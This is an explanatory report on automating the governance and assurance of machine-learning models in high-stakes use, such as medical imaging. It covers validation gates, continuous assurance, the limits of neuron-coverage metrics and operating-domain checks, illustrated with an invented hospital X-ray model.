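# Automating the governance of machine-learning models in high-stakes use

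## What model governance is and what can be automated

Model governance is the set of rules, checks and approvals that determine whether and for what purposes an organisation may use a machine-learning model, and when it may change the model. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the aim more broadly as balancing a model's benefits against its risks, among owners, users and regulators who want different things. Governance matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in medicine or driving. It produces assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. People have mostly produced that evidence by hand, with documents, meetings and signatures, but software can do much of this work.

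A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build one that reads X-rays, developers collect images, ask radiologists to label them, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs closely match the labels. These labelled images are the training data. A model can score well on them and badly on new images, so developers keep other labelled images, the test data, out of training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) adds that test data may include cases chosen to check a particular point.

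### An invented example

In this invented example, eight hospitals share a model that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The model processes 2,000 images a day, of which 40 show the condition, five at each hospital. It must miss no more than 10% of cases, both overall and at each hospital.

That allows four misses a day across the group, or one every two days at any single hospital. The limit is on misses rather than overall accuracy because a model that never flagged anything would still be right about 1,960 of the 2,000 images, or 98%. It applies at each hospital because otherwise all four of a day's permitted misses could fall at one hospital, and the group would meet its overall limit while that hospital lost four of its five cases. A slice is a part of the inputs that testers define and score separately, such as one hospital's images.

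The invented figures are close to real ones. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Collapsed lungs appeared in 21 of 940 examinations (2.2%), and the product found 90% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 97%, so the true miss rate could be between 3% and 29%. The study also counted only collapsed lungs that radiologists judged visible on the X-ray. It did not establish whether the product would meet a 10% limit on missed cases.

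### Why one approval before launch is not enough

Traditionally, a team fills in a document about a model, a committee reads and signs it, and the model goes into use. This works if the model and the conditions it operates in stay the same, but with machine-learning models both soon change.

A committee that needs three weeks per review cannot keep up with a model that is retrained every week. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none reported a scientific way of choosing the interval. One team's training run took three to four hours, so the team started each run when the last one finished. The question of when to retrain has had little direct study since, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), although it comes up throughout industry.

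Even if nobody changes a model, its data can also drift, meaning that the inputs it receives, or how they relate to the right answers, change over time. A hospital may cause drift overnight by buying a new X-ray machine. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, point out that accuracy can then fall while the usual readings of processor load and memory look normal. The model keeps running, and the signed document still describes how it performed at launch.

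Medical-device law has tended to discourage retraining. In the European Union, a significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, and manufacturers may respond by freezing their models, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. China's regulator requires a locked algorithm, as *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains. A manufacturer that changes the algorithm must normally submit the product again. One that only adds training data must do so if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version, even if it improves. US law allows manufacturers to make later changes without a new application if the changes are listed in a predetermined change control plan. Freezing a model keeps it identical to the one the committee saw but does not protect against drift.

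### From proposal to retirement

Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's life into four stages: data management, training, verification and deployment. If a model fails verification, work returns to the data or training stage. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add retirement, which they say descriptions of the life cycle often omit. For the invented X-ray model, the decisions at each stage might be as follows.

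1. The radiology departments, as operators, propose the model. They state its purpose and its operating domain, the conditions under which it would have approval to work, for instance adult patients and certain makes of machine. A joint safety board, the approver, decides whether the project goes ahead.
2. The developer gathers images, trains the model and decides when a version is good enough to hand over.
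3. An independent validator tests that version on images the developer has never held, and decides whether the results support the developer's claims. US bank supervisors ask for something similar under the name "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).
4. The regulator decides whether the developer may sell the model as a medical device. Certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets a stated standard, can form part of this step.
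5. The safety board decides whether the hospitals may use it. The board may ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This step is a gate: a point in the process that a model cannot pass until stated checks succeed.
6. The operators switch it on. They may begin with shadow running, in which the model reads live images but nobody acts on its outputs. Afterwards they watch for drift, and they can suspend the model if it goes wrong.
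7. The developer offers an update. The model in use is now the incumbent and the proposed replacement is the candidate. The validator looks for regressions, losses of performance or of a wanted behaviour that the update has caused, and the board decides again.
8. The board retires the model when it no longer meets the limit or when a better one exists.

The word "validation" causes confusion because the professions involved use it differently. Machine-learning engineers use it for the frequent checks they run on their own model during training to tune it. In software engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues note, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. The validator in step 3 carries out this independent assessment.

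*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows a model through much of this process in Moscow. The company Celsus developed it, the national regulator authorised it, and a city research centre tested it. To pass the accuracy test, a version needed an AUC of at least 0.81. AUC measures how well a model ranks abnormal images above normal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version also had to come within 10% of the developer's own claims on several measures. The first version scored 0.73 and failed. The developer enlarged the training data, changed the architecture and about a month later submitted a version that scored 0.81. The model then went live and processed about 593,000 examinations from 112 facilities over 22 months. The centre sent the developer monthly reports on technical faults and had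 an expert review a small random sample of the outputs.

Later versions did better, though not steadily. Between the fourth and fifth tests, the share of abnormal examinations the model detected fell from 92% to 85%, while the share of normal ones it correctly cleared rose from 78% to 93%. The fifth version still passed because the criteria compared it with the developer's claims, not with the previous version. The accuracy figures are based on a set of only 100 examinations, and two of the paper's authors work for the developer.

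### Three levels of automation

Software can collect the evidence, run the checks, or take the decision. Each of these hands over more than the one before.

The system that trains and tests a model collects evidence by recording the data, code and version it used and the results. In the architecture described in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), this record is a by-product of development, so nobody has to reconstruct it before an audit. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) specifies that each record must contain a check's measurement and pass or fail result, digital fingerprints of the files the check read, an expiry date and the signature of whoever ran the check. A person still reads and judges the evidence.

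This modest level is far from routine. Foalem and colleagues, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, studied 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged ordinary training metrics and rarely recorded fairness measures or results for subgroups.

A program can also check a model against fixed thresholds. In the invented example, it would compute nine miss rates, one overall and one for each hospital, and compare each with 10%. Suppose the test set holds 100 collapsed lungs from each hospital, about twenty days' worth, and the model misses eight at each of seven hospitals and sixteen at the eighth. The model passes overall because it missed 72 of 800, or 9%, but it fails at the eighth hospital, where it missed 16%. The program can report this within minutes of each retraining, and the safety board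 then decides what to do.

The board drops out when software takes the decision itself. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a gate for language models in which an operator sets a minimum score $\theta_i$ for each criterion $i$. A model $m$ is eligible for a use $u$ only if

$$s_i(m,u) \ge \theta_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $s_i$ is its score on that criterion. The software takes any model that falls short out of the pool that answers requests and marks it for re-examination. The trial was small, with 49 annotated cases spread over five criteria. Other systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues quarantine a model or revoke its approval when it crosses a limit.

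An automatic decision can be wrong because its evidence is out of date. Rerunning every check after every change takes a lot of computation, so teams reuse old results for whatever they believe has not changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that returns "release" or "hold" and determines independently which checks are mandatory. It held the release in eight of the nine manipulations and faults they tried, while a gate that relied on the scheduler's list of passed jobs, which they describe as common practice, held it in one. The remaining case, a check that depended on an undeclared file, got past every gate. To see how common this is, they replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects. Reuse saved 83% of the computation, but in 3.3% of changes it relied on a result whose underlying code or settings had since changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Adding the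 code that each step imports to its list of dependencies, which software can do automatically, cut the 3.3% to 0.4% and kept nearly all of the saving.

Releasing and withdrawing a model also carry different risks. If software wrongly holds back a candidate, the hospitals keep the incumbent, but if it wrongly withdraws the incumbent, radiologists lose the flags on 2,000 images a day, perhaps without warning. That is a reason to automate the two decisions separately. Many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed keep people in the process, especially for high-risk decisions and where the right answers are scarce, but few tested their methods over long periods in real use.

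### The proposal for continuous assurance

*Data-Centric Governance*, a position paper by McGregor and Hostetler (2023), sets out much of this programme. It adapts continuous integration, in which software developers run automated tests after every change to the code, to governance and calls the result "continuous assurance". Each requirement becomes a dataset and a program that scores the model on it. For the X-ray model, this would be labelled images from all eight hospitals, a program that counts misses, and the 10% threshold. The evaluations run on every new version, and monitoring continues after release. If the model breaks a requirement in use, the software either shuts it down or alerts people.

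McGregor and Hostetler ask for datasets that cover more than typical cases. These should include examples outside the model's scope, to check that it recognises them, difficult examples just inside it, and every past incident as a permanent test. They divide the work among four teams. A product team sets the requirements, a data team collects the data, a solution team builds the model, and a verification team holds the test data and decides whether the model may ship. The teams are kept separate because requirements tend to slide towards whatever the model can already do if builders and verifiers merge, and nobody can trust a high score if builders can see the test data.

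Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to spot manipulated videos, illustrates the need for good test data. The entry that came first on footage Facebook had made itself scored about 83%. On videos from actual users, it scored about 57% and dropped to 905th place.

The paper supports its larger claims, that the method shortens the time to deployment, raises quality and lowers risk, with argument illustrated by two invented companies. G-Corp runs all its evaluations automatically and notices that a new, larger model handles noise worse. N-Corp skips the noise test, because it takes extra effort and the previous version passed, and releases the model with that fault. The example shows how a regression can go unnoticed in a manual process, but not how often that happens or whether the time saved outweighs the work of building the datasets. According to the paper, the data team often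 has to outnumber all the others. The Moscow mammography project is closer to real evidence, since a model did improve under repeated outside testing, but it had no comparison model that went without such testing.

McGregor and Hostetler also expect the final approval to become a formality when teams do all this well. That holds only if the datasets capture what matters, and one of their own examples shows a dataset that did not. Amazon's standard test for devices that respond to "Alexa" used mostly speakers with a standard Nebraska accent, and such devices worked less well for Black users. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) later examined 26 widely used tests of language models in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* and listed 57 ways a test can mislead someone deciding whether to deploy a model. By their scoring, which relies on expert judgement, all 26 tests carried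 significant risk on at least one count.

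## Which software-assurance practices carry over to learned models

Engineers developed methods for assuring the software in aircraft, trains and medical devices long before learned models came into wide use. These methods generally assume that somebody wrote down what the program should do and that a reader can follow how the code does it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars and drones, lists explicit specifications, predictable interfaces and traceable execution among the assumptions that learned components undermine. Some practices hardly depend on these assumptions because they involve examining the system from outside or organising people's work. Practices that rely on reading the code need adapting or stop working.

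| Practice | What engineers do in ordinary software | For a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Record every version so that they can rebuild it | Carries over, once extended to data, weights and settings |
| Hazard analysis | Work out how the system could cause harm | Carries over |
| Independent review | Have people outside the team check the work | Carries over, with data and training added |
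| Tool qualification | Show that the tools they rely on give right answers | Carries over for checking tools, only partly for training software |
| Requirements tracing | Link each requirement to code and tests | Needs adapting: link requirements to data and tests |
| Change impact analysis | Work out what a change can affect and retest that | Needs adapting: retest the whole model |
| Structural coverage | Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | Fails for the model, works for the code around it |

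### Practices that carry over

A version-control system stores every change to a program's source code, and a developer with the code and the right build tools can recreate any past version. For a learned model, the record also has to include the data, the training settings and the finished weights. Two teams can run the same training script and get different models if their images, labels or settings differ. Even if those match, random starting weights can lead to different models. Zheng and colleagues would also include written assumptions about when a component works, and revise them along with the model and the evidence from its use. Even with this record, a reviewer can't compare two versions of a model by reading the changes line by line, as they can with a program. Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, and the reviewer can't tell from a list of the changed numbers how the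 model now behaves.

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For the hypothetical X-ray model, the harm is a patient whose collapsed lung goes untreated because nobody looks at the image in time. The model may have missed the case, the image may never have reached the model, the flag may have appeared beside another patient's name, or a radiologist may have taken the absence of a flag as an all-clear. An analyst can find all of these causes without knowing anything about the model's weights, but must also add causes that ordinary software lacks, such as drift or an image unlike anything in the training data.

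Independent review also carries over, but reviewers have more to examine. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) argues that reviewers must examine the training data, the training process and the finished model. Traditional certification has no equivalent of the check on training data, which the paper compares to judging a programmer's experience and skills. The paper applies the scheme to a malware detector to see whether attackers could fool it. The training data passed because it contained no planted examples. The training process failed because it included neither of two techniques for hardening a model against attack. The model also failed, catching none of the malware that the researchers had disguised. Testing the model alone would have revealed that failure, but reviewing the training process also provided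 a reason for it.

Engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it another way first have to show that the tool works. This step, called tool qualification, matters more as software takes over more of governance. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) covers it for aviation tools that measure how thoroughly tests exercise a program. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later published a report on such tools, with a prototype test suite and results for three of them.

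The same approach works for the program that compares the invented model's miss rates with the 10% limit. An engineer gives the program results for which the right verdict is known. Ten misses in 100 cases should pass and 11 should fail. In a harder test, the model crashes on six of a hospital's 100 collapsed-lung cases and misses eight of the rest. The model should fail, because the six patients whose cases crashed got no flag either, which makes the miss rate 14%. A badly written program might drop the crashes, calculate 8 out of 94, or 8.5%, and pass the model.

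Training software is harder to qualify than a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program. Faults in either can end up in the product. Engineers can check a compiler's output against the source code, but nobody can say in advance which weights a training run should produce, so engineers have to rely mainly on testing the trained model.

### Tracing requirements to data

In safety-critical software, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, because code that no requirement calls for may be a mistake.

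The X-ray model may miss at most 10% of cases at each hospital, but no line of its code or identifiable group of its weights implements that rule. Ashmore and colleagues argue that the data encode what developers want from the model, so an engineer can instead link the rule to training images from all eight hospitals and to eight test slices. These links make some gaps easy to see. For example, if the operating domain includes patients over 80 and the training set has none, nothing supports the model's use on them.

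Tracing backwards, from implementation to requirements, works less well. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model could learn to recognise the tube and mostly flag patients who are already under treatment. No requirement calls for detecting tubes, but the model has no separate piece of code that would reveal this behaviour. To find it, someone has to suspect the problem and measure the model's performance separately on untreated patients.

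### "Changing anything changes everything"

When a programmer alters one function, an engineer can trace which other parts of the program use it and rerun only the tests for those parts. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) explained why this approach doesn't work for learned models. Training sets all of a model's weights together, so if the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change the weights on every other input. Adding or removing an input, or changing a training setting, can have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

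A small invented calculation shows how it happens. Suppose a model gives each image the score

$$s = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and flags it if $s$ is above 0.4. The measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly always equal. A developer removes $x_1$, and retraining produces roughly $s = x_2$. Most scores stay the same, but an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ used to score 0.5 and now scores 0, so the model no longer flags it. The developer did nothing to $x_2$, yet its weight doubled.

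In the invented hospital example, the model missed 16 of 100 test cases at the eighth hospital and 8 of 100 at each of the other seven. Suppose the developer adds more images from the eighth hospital and retrains the model. Misses there fall to 9, but misses at the third hospital rise to 12. Total misses fall from 72 to 69 out of 800, but the third hospital now exceeds the limit, even though the developer did not intend to change its results.

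The principle describes what can happen, and a light retraining may leave nearly every output unchanged. But nobody can establish that by reading the code, so the validator has to rerun all the model's tests, including the regression tests that compare it with the model currently in use. Impact analysis still works for changes outside the model. For example, changing the colour of the flag on a radiologist's screen cannot alter how the current model scores an image, so the existing test results for those scores remain valid.

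### Structural coverage in ordinary software

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code a set of tests runs. The simplest version, statement coverage, is the share of statements that at least one test runs. Decision coverage also requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision in the program.

For the most critical software, aviation rules also require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Many developers think this is difficult and exorbitantly expensive, according to an industry survey reported by Hayhurst and Veerhusen in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

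The code around the invented X-ray model might move an image to the top of the radiologists' list if A and (B or C), where A is "the patient is an adult", B is "the model's score is above the threshold" and C is "the referring doctor marked the case as urgent". Four tests are enough for this decision.

| Test | A | B | C | Moves to the top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
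| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here, and the reduction grows quickly with more conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

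Suppose the programmer forgot about urgent cases and wrote "A and B". Tests 1 and 2 alone achieve decision coverage, and the faulty program passes both, but test 4 exposes the mistake. All four tests would miss a misplaced bracket. The decision "(A and B) or C" gives the right answer in every row of the table, but it would wrongly move urgent children to the top. Full coverage therefore does not prove that a program is correct. Measuring coverage is useful because any gap shows the engineer exactly which condition nobody has tested.

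### Why a single X-ray covers a whole network

A simple neural network consists of layers of small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A short loop of code repeats this calculation for every neuron. The code contains no instruction such as "if the edge of the lung is visible", so every line runs for every image.

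Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) does not help. A programmer could write the maximum of zero and a neuron's total as an explicit decision, "if the total is above zero", and tests would then have to produce both outcomes. But a single image will almost certainly produce both, because some of the thousands of neurons will have positive totals and others negative ones. Since the decision has only one condition, that image also achieves MC/DC.

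In the invented example, the first of the day's 2,000 images would bring coverage of the network's code to 100%. The other 1,999, including at least 39 of the 40 collapsed lungs, could not raise it further. An untrained network with random weights would get the same score, because training changes the weights but not the code.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reported that in most of the systems tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

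### Neuron coverage as a substitute

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons in place of lines of code. A neuron is covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

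*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Researchers also devised a counterpart of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). One form, sign-sign coverage, counts the pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers in which a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of the other (*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, 2020). Usman, Sun and colleagues present a tool that calculates six such measures, including a version of MC/DC, in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022).

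The case for neuron coverage is that ordinary tests rarely activate unusual combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells faces from cars but mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Testers would probably miss the error because few test images show clowns. Their program, DeepXplore, searched for inputs that both activated more neurons and caused several networks built for the same task to disagree. On a laptop, it found about one error per second, averaged over the networks tested. One self-driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into a guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

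DeepXplore searched for inputs that both activated more neurons and made similar models disagree, so its success does not show that coverage found the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such results mainly to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model produce a wrong output. In the paper's preliminary experiments, these examples were spread throughout the space that the coverage measures divide up.

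Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea by raising coverage. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack methods so that a network would make mistakes. They added a term to the attacks that rewarded spreading activity over more neurons, and varied its strength. This produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage, for eight networks that read handwritten digits, classified small photographs or steered cars. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities that a good test set should have.

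Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the network in only two of the 64 cases, and a negative correlation in 33. Its correlation with how natural the images looked was strongly positive in one case and negative in 44. Its correlation with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes was strongly positive in three cases and negative in 21.

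An experiment with digits helps explain the uneven answers. The researchers started with 30 images of each digit and used a program to alter them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the images, though only 10% had originally been eights. Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so the program could raise coverage by making other digits look like eights to the network.

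The average share of images that fooled the networks fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its greatest strength. Some decline was to be expected, because the term competes with the attack in shaping the same small alterations. All the mistakes the study counted were also deliberately provoked. It therefore concludes only that testers should not make neuron coverage their target, although coverage may have other uses.

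The paper also gives a reason, independent of these experiments, to doubt neuron coverage as a measure. Suppose one neuron in a driving network responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture with both covers both neurons, so the tester has no reason to add a picture of a stop sign without a vehicle. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but one of those patterns is enough for full coverage. Real neurons also often respond to several different things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so it is unclear what covering such a neuron means.

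### Newer coverage measures

Later research has mostly confirmed these doubts. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey that includes 19 empirical studies, finds only weak links between structural coverage and a model's robustness or fairness, and reports that raising coverage does not necessarily reveal more errors. Surprise coverage, which measures how much a network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data, does better in some of the studies. In one, a form of surprise coverage identified inputs that cause mistakes better than the network's own uncertainty did, but two others found that uncertainty worked better than the coverage measures they tried.

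Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure from 2023, removes the threshold. It calculates how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together, over the whole test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

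NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests run first and 100 if the +10 and −10 tests do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for several image-recognition networks, the score varied by up to 10.42%. A gate based on NLC could pass a model on one run and reject it on the next because the same images came in a different order. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

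In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They compared text alterations that left the model's answer unchanged, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow", with alterations that made it answer wrongly, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne". If coverage were sensitive to errors, the second kind should raise it noticeably more, but the average difference was 0.32%. Almost all of the gain in coverage came from adding new text of any kind.

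Coverage was better at recognising varied test sets, ranking them in the expected order in 26 of 33 settings on classification tasks. The expected order is based on the assumption that thousands of different texts are more varied than thousands of altered copies of a few. Kim and colleagues dispute the same assumption for images, because noisy copies of well-chosen pictures can produce nearly the full range of activity inside a network. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the inside of the model, which a hospital that buys a commercial product may not have.

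None of this work provides a coverage figure that a gate could use as evidence of safety. The survey suggests measuring coverage of the inputs and outputs instead. For the X-ray model, that could mean checking whether the tests include every hospital and every make of machine in the operating domain.

### The code around the model

Every practice in the table, including MC/DC, applies to the ordinary code around the network, because programmers wrote that code and it has real branches. It fetches the X-ray from the hospital's archive, prepares it, compares the model's score with a threshold and sends the flag to the right list.

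Such code can cause failures that look like faults in the model. In some X-ray files the lowest brightness value means black, and in others it means white. Suppose the eighth hospital in the invented example uses the second format, and the branch of code that should reverse its images contains a mistake. The test images had all been converted to the first format beforehand, so the model passes at every hospital. In live use it receives inverted images from the eighth hospital and may miss most of the five cases there each day. The developer could spend weeks gathering images and retraining the model without fixing the problem. A statement coverage report would have shown before launch that no test had run the reversing branch.

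Many of the risks Sculley and colleagues identify are in this surrounding system. They include configuration mistakes, dependence on data that somebody else may change, and "undeclared consumers", meaning other programs that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. If a hospital's bed-planning software started reading the X-ray flags, a seemingly harmless change to the flagging threshold could disrupt admissions. Another risk is a hidden feedback loop, in which the model's flags influence how radiologists label the next set of training images.

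The training program is ordinary code too, and testing the finished model does not reliably expose mistakes in that code. Kim and colleagues point out that developers count coding errors and badly chosen settings as faults in a neural network, whereas research on test coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples. In one experiment, they tested 101 versions of an image-recognition network, each with deliberately inserted faults of the kind developers make. The standard test images exposed 44 of the faulty versions. Slightly altered copies of test images, which the original network still classified as before, exposed 46. Some of the inserted faults may have been harmless, but the result is a good reason to keep reviewing training code by hand.

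The objection does not address the model's own errors. A model that misses 16% of cases at one hospital will still miss them if the surrounding code is flawless. Sculley and colleagues also do not count how many failures come from each source, so their list does not show how a team should divide its effort between the model and the code around it.

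## Turning requirements into checks a machine can run

Suppose the safety board in the invented hospital example writes that "the model must work equally well at every hospital". A program can't check this requirement as written, because it doesn't specify what counts as working, on which patients, how large a difference matters or how certain the result must be. Two engineers could code it differently and get opposite results for the same model. The board has to settle these points by choosing a metric, a dataset, a threshold, a list of slices and a confidence level.

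McGregor and Hostetler use their two invented companies to show what happens when a company leaves a requirement undefined. Both companies require "fairness across demographic groups". G-Corp defines it as statistically equivalent error rates and collects test data for each group. N-Corp doesn't define it, so its verifiers check only that the model takes no sensitive attributes as inputs. But the model takes the user's location, which correlates with those attributes, and after release it treats some groups worse than others. McGregor and Hostetler also advise setting numerical targets before engineers start building, so that nobody fits the targets to the data and design already chosen.

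### The X-ray requirement in full

The board might settle on the following.

| Part | Choice for the invented X-ray model |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of patients with a collapsed lung for whom no flag reached the radiologists, crashes included |
| Dataset | Consecutive X-rays from all eight hospitals, in the format of live images, which the developer has never held |
| Threshold | 10% |
| Slices | Each hospital, and the whole group |
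| Confidence level | 95% |

The X-rays are consecutive because anyone who picks cases by hand may favour the obvious ones. They stay in the format used in live operation so that the test also runs the code that prepares each hospital's images.

The threshold replaces the word "equally", which taken literally would require the same miss rate at every hospital. No test could confirm that. If the model truly missed 8% of cases at two hospitals, tests of 100 cases at each would still differ by four or more misses about a third of the time. A model that missed 30% of cases at every hospital would meet the requirement, and a developer could meet it by making the model worse at its best hospital. A 10% ceiling on the miss rate at each hospital comes closer to what the board wants.

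The confidence level determines whether the doubt counts for or against the model when a test is too small to be conclusive. With 100 cases of collapsed lung from a hospital, three reasonable rules give very different limits.

| Rule | Most misses allowed in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Pass if the observed miss rate is at most 10% | 10 |
| Pass only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 10% | 4 |
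| Pass unless the test shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 10% | 15 |

The model that missed 16 cases at the eighth hospital and eight at each of the others fails only at the eighth under the first and third rules. Under the second it fails at every hospital, because eight misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. It also fails overall, because 72 misses in 800 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 11%. Suppose the board picks the second rule, so that uncertainty counts against the model. A model whose true miss rate at a hospital is above 10% then has at most a 5% chance of passing there, provided the test cases are typical of that hospital's patients. A larger test would let a good model pass with a miss rate closer to 10%.

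A model that flagged all 2,000 images would still pass at every hospital because it would never miss a case, but it would be useless. The board therefore adds a second metric and allows false alarms on at most 5% of the images without a collapsed lung, or 98 of the 1,960 a day.

### Stating the operating domain

A test result applies only to the conditions the test covered. Engineers first wrote down such conditions for self-driving cars, as the "operational design domain" in which the car should run safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that safety claims depend on that domain, so something has to detect when the system leaves it.

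According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers can state the domain as facts about the situation or as properties of the data. The paper cites Cappi and colleagues, who did both for a system that uses a camera to help aircraft land. They translated the operating conditions into requirements on the images, then checked whether a dataset of runway pictures covered them.

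For the X-ray model, most of the facts about the situation are in the header of each image file. Software can check that the patient is at least 18, that the machine is on the approved list and that the image is a frontal view. If a field is empty, the software should treat the image as outside the domain.

The second check uses the image itself. A program reduces each image to a list of numbers, such as its brightness, contrast and sharpness, and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. The developer might set a cut-off that 99% of ordinary images fall within. An inverted image from the eighth hospital would pass the header check, because the patient is an adult and the machine is approved, but its pale lungs and dark bones would put it far outside the cut-off.

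At that setting, the software also sets aside about 20 of the 2,000 images on an ordinary day. It should show these to radiologists marked "not analysed", so that nobody mistakes the missing flag for an all-clear. If one of them shows a collapsed lung in a patient who meets the written conditions, the board should count it as a miss. Otherwise the developer could meet the 10% limit by setting difficult images aside. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues, has a detector of this kind that can stop doubtful outputs from directly affecting the car's behaviour.

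Neither check guarantees a right answer inside the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* describes grey areas within it, where the training data were insufficient or wrong, or where the model learned the wrong patterns from them. An adult with an unusually shaped chest could pass both checks and still get a wrong result. Complete specifications are also hard to write, because engineers often choose a learned model when they cannot describe every case it will have to handle.

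### Getting the data before deployment

The dataset in the X-ray requirement must represent the hospitals where the model will work. The best source of such data is a deployed system, but the developer needs that data to build a system fit to deploy. McGregor and Hostetler call this the "data paradox" and offer two remedies.

Developers who lack real data can begin with realistic substitutes. Google, for example, ran a telephone answering service from 2007 to 2010, mainly to collect speech for training transcription software. Developers can also limit the first release to conditions their data cover, then widen it as real data arrive. In the paper's illustration, G-Corp and N-Corp each plan to sell a device in 30 countries but have data from only one. G-Corp sells its device in that country and runs pilots in the other 29. N-Corp's managers overrule their verifiers and ship everywhere. N-Corp's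 device performs badly in 29 countries, and the company has to recall it in all 30.

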